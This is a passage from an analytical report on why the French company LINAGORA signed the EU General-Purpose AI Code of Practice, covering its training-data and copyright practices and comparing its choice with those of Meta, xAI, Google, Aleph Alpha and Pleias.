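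Hunter also explains why the team did not switch to openly licensed text alone. After selecting the best material, the team had about 500 billion tokens of French web text and 225 billion from other sources, nearly all of them scanned documents. Luciole-8B trained on about 5 trillion tokens, of which about 1.5 trillion were French. The team would have to use each French text about twice on average with both sources, or nearly seven times without the web text. Much of what remained without it would be old books with scanning errors and the prejudices of their period.

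The Swiss AI Initiative (2026) reports a similar choice in its training-data summary for Apertus 1.5. It filtered large public datasets for opt-outs retrospectively, using the same list of robots.txt files as for the first Apertus, so it may have missed websites that opted out between the two versions. For two image datasets, it also kept material from sites that were not on its list. LINAGORA was stricter on that point with Lucie, because it removed sites without a robots.txt file.

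Rightsholders should be able to learn more about Luciole from its training-data summaries. The Commission's template has a section on how the provider dealt with limits on text and data mining (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026, *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*). The summary matters most for the conversational version of Luciole-8B, because OpenLLM France released that model before the data from its final rounds of training. According to the model card, that data will be published "soon". AIAL gives that summary an A for transparency and a B+ for usefulness, below the A+ it gives the base models' summary.

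## Why did LINAGORA sign, and how does its choice compare with those of others?

LINAGORA does not seem to have explained publicly why it signed the Code, though it may have done so in a social media post or newsletter. When its staff describe Lucie and Luciole in talks and on project pages, they mention the AI Act but not the Code. Judging from the company's business and stated aims, the most likely reasons are that signing required little of it and gave it something to show customers who care about European rules.

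### What LINAGORA has said

In a profile for job applicants, LINAGORA says its mission is to protect the independence of its customers and "the digital sovereignty of States, particularly France and Europe". It calls its approach a "3rd Digital Way", an alternative to the American and Chinese giants.

That helps explain why a software company would train language models from scratch when so many free ones exist. Hunter argues that a company adapting someone else's open-weight model inherits the model's biases and cannot see what data went into it. The skills needed to train models stay with the few organisations that can afford to use them. She also worries that English dominates training data, which affects how well a model knows the French language and French history, politics, cooking and law. On data rights, OpenLLM France argues that the long-term benefits of sharing training data "far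 outweigh" the loss of performance.

The project has become stricter about its data. Lucie's training set included data under non-commercial licences, but Hunter (2025), in *Construire des LLM de taille moyenne véritablement ouverts, centrés sur le français*, told an open-science conference that the newer models avoid such data.

People at LINAGORA have not always agreed on how open a model must be. DebConf's *Michel-Marie MAUDET*, a profile of one of the company's speakers, states that he requires all training data to be public. Jean-Pierre Lorré, who leads LINAGORA's AI research team, is more flexible. He said in *Jean-Pierre Lorre*, an Open Source Initiative interview about the effort to define open-source AI, that LINAGORA had started from the same view but found it very restrictive. The company came to accept a description of the data detailed enough for a skilled person to build an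 equivalent system. Both standards are higher than the Code's, which does not require a developer to publish any data, so LINAGORA could sign without changing its principles.

LINAGORA's staff also use compliance with European law as a selling point. In *Open, Transparent, and Responsible AI*, a talk scheduled for October 2025, Neugebauer (2025) promised to show how public resources such as the Jean Zay supercomputer make possible "sovereign AI" that complies with the AI Act and the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. Such descriptions are somewhat generous, given Luciole's missing copyright warning and complaints channel.

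Lorré's interview comes closest to a reason for signing, although he was discussing the definition of open-source AI, not the Code. He said that a law with exceptions for open source could not rest on "a fuzzy basis". He wanted a certification process, templates and guides to good practice, partly to expose "Open Source washing", when companies call a model open without releasing much. The Code has no certification process, but it offers a template and a public list of signatories, which would probably appeal to someone with these views.

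### What it stood to gain

LINAGORA most plausibly signed to gain credibility with customers, especially public bodies. It sells to large public and private organisations. A ministry choosing a language model cannot easily check a developer's claim to comply with the AI Act, but it can look the developer up on the Commission's list of signatories. Although being listed does not prove compliance, it puts LINAGORA beside Google and Microsoft, which is useful to a small company bidding for a contract.

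However, LINAGORA does not sign everything the Commission offers. More than 230 companies have joined the AI Pact, a set of voluntary pledges to prepare early for the AI Act, but the European Commission does not list LINAGORA among them. The European Commission (2026) also did not include LINAGORA among the 266 signatories of a separate code on labelling AI-generated content in November 2026. Joining either would have been an easy way to advertise support for European rules, so LINAGORA probably did not sign the General-Purpose AI Code for its reputation alone. Of the three, only that code deals mainly with the duties of companies that train models.

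LINAGORA probably signed before early February 2026. The Commission's first list had 27 names, counting xAI, and the April list had 29, with LINAGORA and Black Forest Labs added. *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* (2026), a newsletter of 3 February 2026, already gave the number of signatories as 29. The simplest explanation is that the Commission had added both companies by then.

At that point, LINAGORA was preparing to release Luciole, whose two larger models would get no extra time to comply. It therefore had good reason to settle how it would show that it met its new duties. This is again an inference, but it would explain why LINAGORA signed months after the first group.

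Signing also required little of LINAGORA. Only the copyright chapter is likely to bind the company for its current models, and the drafters made that chapter easier for it to follow. As the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) points out, the final version drops an obligation to make reasonable efforts to find out about protected content that others had crawled and whether they had respected opt-outs. Most of Lucie's web text came from other organisations' datasets, so this obligation would have applied directly to LINAGORA. The company had checked opt-outs for Lucie anyway, but signing the final text did not commit it to investigating every dataset it might use in future.

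### Why other developers signed

The cost of signing varies a great deal between developers:

| Developer | Chapters | Main work involved |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Google | all three, as far as is known | documenting closed models, copyright measures, ten safety commitments |
| Aleph Alpha | transparency and copyright, according to its plans before signing | documentation and copyright measures |
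| LINAGORA | probably transparency and copyright | copyright policy, warnings to users, complaints channel |
| Pleias | probably transparency and copyright | much the same as LINAGORA, with fewer web opt-outs to check |
| xAI | safety and security only | ten safety commitments |

Aleph Alpha has given the warmest explanation for signing, and LINAGORA could have published much the same statement. In *A Signature and a Stance*, Aleph Alpha says that it helped shape the Code at the AI Office's invitation and that progress comes from engaging with rules instead of resisting them. It values the Code's proportionality and its emphasis on transparency towards authorities and firms that build on a model. Aleph Alpha also had a commercial interest in presenting itself this way, since it calls transparency central to building trust with customers.

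Google was more reluctant. Its *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice* says the company hopes the Code will help Europeans get good AI tools quickly, which it thinks could raise Europe's annual output by 8% by 2034. It also says that the AI Act and the Code risk slowing the development of AI in Europe. The day after the Code came out, OpenAI announced that it would sign, and tied the decision to its plans to expand in Europe.

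Mistral AI, the largest French developer, signed weeks after its chief executive had joined other European business leaders in asking the EU to pause parts of the AI Act for two years. A company can evidently dislike the law and still find signing the code the most convenient way to comply with it.

Pleias is the best comparison for LINAGORA. Both are small French developers that publish their training data, and neither is on the lists for the AI Pact or the labelling code. The main difference is that Pleias led the work on Common Corpus, a collection of text that is out of copyright or under an open licence, whereas LINAGORA relied mostly on web pages. The Code's rules on web opt-outs therefore matter less to Pleias, and signing was probably even less of a burden for it. Pleias also signed earlier, in time for the list of 4 August 2025.

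Not all open developers sign, though. The Swiss AI Initiative, which built Apertus, was not on the September 2026 list of signatories. LINAGORA could have published everything it has published about Lucie without signing.

xAI made almost the opposite choice to LINAGORA's. When it announced in July 2025 that it would sign the safety chapter, it said that it supported AI safety but considered the copyright provisions an overreach and other parts of the Code harmful to innovation. It therefore accepted the most demanding chapter and turned down the other two. The European Commission says that xAI must show by "alternative adequate means" that it meets the transparency and copyright duties.

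### Why Meta refused

Meta announced on 18 July 2025 that it would not sign the Code. In a LinkedIn post quoted by a law firm on Mondaq, its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, wrote that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI". He said the Code created legal uncertainties for developers and that some of its measures went far beyond the AI Act.

He had a point about uncertainty. Crowell & Moring call the relationship between the AI Act and copyright law complex, because copyright is still essentially national law and the Act applies to developers outside the EU. The Code does not settle such questions. Taylor Wessing note, for example, that the Code names robots.txt as a standard to respect but also allows rightsholders to use other suitable methods. A developer therefore cannot be sure that checking robots.txt is enough.

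But most of this uncertainty comes from the law itself, which applies to Meta whether or not it signs. According to Andrews, writing for the privacy association IAPP, the Commission argued that signatories would have less paperwork and more legal certainty than developers that chose another route. That can be true even if the Code leaves a good deal unclear.

Kaplan's other claim is harder to support. The transparency chapter follows Article 53 closely. In the copyright chapter, Meta could fairly object to the complaints channel and the safeguards against infringing output, since the Act mentions neither and requires only a policy for complying with copyright law, in particular with opt-outs. The safety chapter is much more detailed than Article 55, which sets general duties to evaluate models, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep models secure. But a code of practice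 is meant to turn general duties into specific steps, and a developer that dislikes the steps can propose others.

That freedom is limited in practice because the Commission encourages even non-signatories to measure themselves against the Code. Kaplan's complaint is therefore more reasonable than it first looks, although "far beyond" is still an exaggeration.

Other companies shared some of Meta's objections. When the Code came out, the trade association CCIA, whose members include Google and Meta, said the Code still placed a disproportionate burden on AI developers. Google signed anyway, so the two companies seem to have disagreed less about the Code itself than about whether refusing to sign was worth it.

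### Meta's models and Lucie

It would be easy to conclude that a small French company accepted rules that Meta found too heavy, but the two were not facing the same rules. Meta trained the largest version of Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. By the usual formula, this took:

6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

That is nearly four times the threshold for systemic risk and about 300 times the compute used for Lucie. Signing the whole Code would therefore have committed Meta to the safety chapter, which LINAGORA did not need to consider.

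Meta also could not have relied on the open-source exemption for a model of that size. Llama's licence would probably have disqualified the model anyway, because companies with more than 700 million monthly users need separate permission from Meta. Lucie's Apache 2.0 licence has no such limit.

Meta also released Llama's weights without the data it was trained on. LINAGORA published most of Lucie's training data, and OW2, an open-source software association, describes Lucie as one of the first models to meet the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI. Documenting its data for a regulator was therefore a smaller step for LINAGORA than it would have been for Meta.

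### Has anyone changed course?

In September 2026, a month after enforcement began, Meta was still missing from the Commission's list of signatories, and xAI had still signed only the safety chapter. However, Meta has signed the code on labelling AI-generated content, which the Commission cites as a sign of support from prominent AI companies. Meta evidently objected to this particular Code rather than to signing EU codes in general.

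The major Chinese developers are also absent. In February 2026, *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* described them and Meta as the notable gaps, and neither DeepSeek nor Alibaba was on the September list. Their absence is harder to interpret than Meta's because Meta explained its own.

Between April and September 2026, the number of signatories without xAI's restriction fell from 28 to 21. Eight small organisations disappeared from the list: Accexible, AI Alignment Solutions, Cyber Institute, Euc Inovação Portugal, Humane Technology, Lawise, re-inventa and Virtuo Turing. AI Studio Delta was added.

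The Commission gives no reason on the page. It had already shortened the list by 1 August 2026, the day before its enforcement powers began, which suggests a connection. Some of the eight may have withdrawn to avoid questions from the AI Office about their commitments, or the AI Office may have removed organisations that did not develop general-purpose models. The second explanation seems more likely, since eight separate withdrawals in a few months would be quite a coincidence and none of the eight is well known for training such models.

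LINAGORA stayed on the list when the eight others came off it. If they left by choice, LINAGORA could have left too but decided to remain. If the AI Office removed them, it presumably regards LINAGORA as a genuine model developer.

### A voice in how the Code works

Signatories can also join the Signatory Taskforce, where they discuss with the AI Office how to apply the Code. *AI model developers see EU launch task force* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that it first met on 30 January 2026, with OpenAI, Google and Microsoft among its members. Membership is optional and most signatories have joined, according to *EU AI Office Establishes Signatory Taskforce to Guide Compliance* (Werner, 2026). The AI Office chairs the group and must convene it at least once a year. Members can comment on draft guidance, but the AI Office also consults the public separately.

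LINAGORA may have signed partly to get this kind of access. Lorré had already taken part in defining open-source AI because he found that LINAGORA and its competitors meant different things by the term. The taskforce would let the company make the same case to the regulator, in a group where most of the best-known members sell closed models. But the Commission had probably listed LINAGORA as a signatory by the time it announced the taskforce, so the taskforce itself is unlikely to have prompted the signature.

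LINAGORA is more likely than not a member of the taskforce, since most signatories are, but its membership is not confirmed. The AI Office publishes the members' names in the taskforce's rules of procedure, known as the Vademecum.

The group has met more often than its rules require, and held its fourth meeting on 17 July 2026. Much of it was of little direct use to a developer like LINAGORA. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026) reports discussion of "marginal-risk" clauses, which cover what a developer may do when a competitor releases a potentially unsafe system. CADE does not mention a separate group for open-source developers, which would suit LINAGORA better.

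The copyright part of the meeting was more relevant to LINAGORA. The AI Office reviewed the measure on telling rightsholders about web crawlers. According to CADE, the Office also expects developers to publish any other methods they use to identify and respect opt-outs. LINAGORA has already published a description of one such method, its check of robots.txt files for Lucie. For Luciole, it would need to publish the same details, including the date of the robots.txt files it used.
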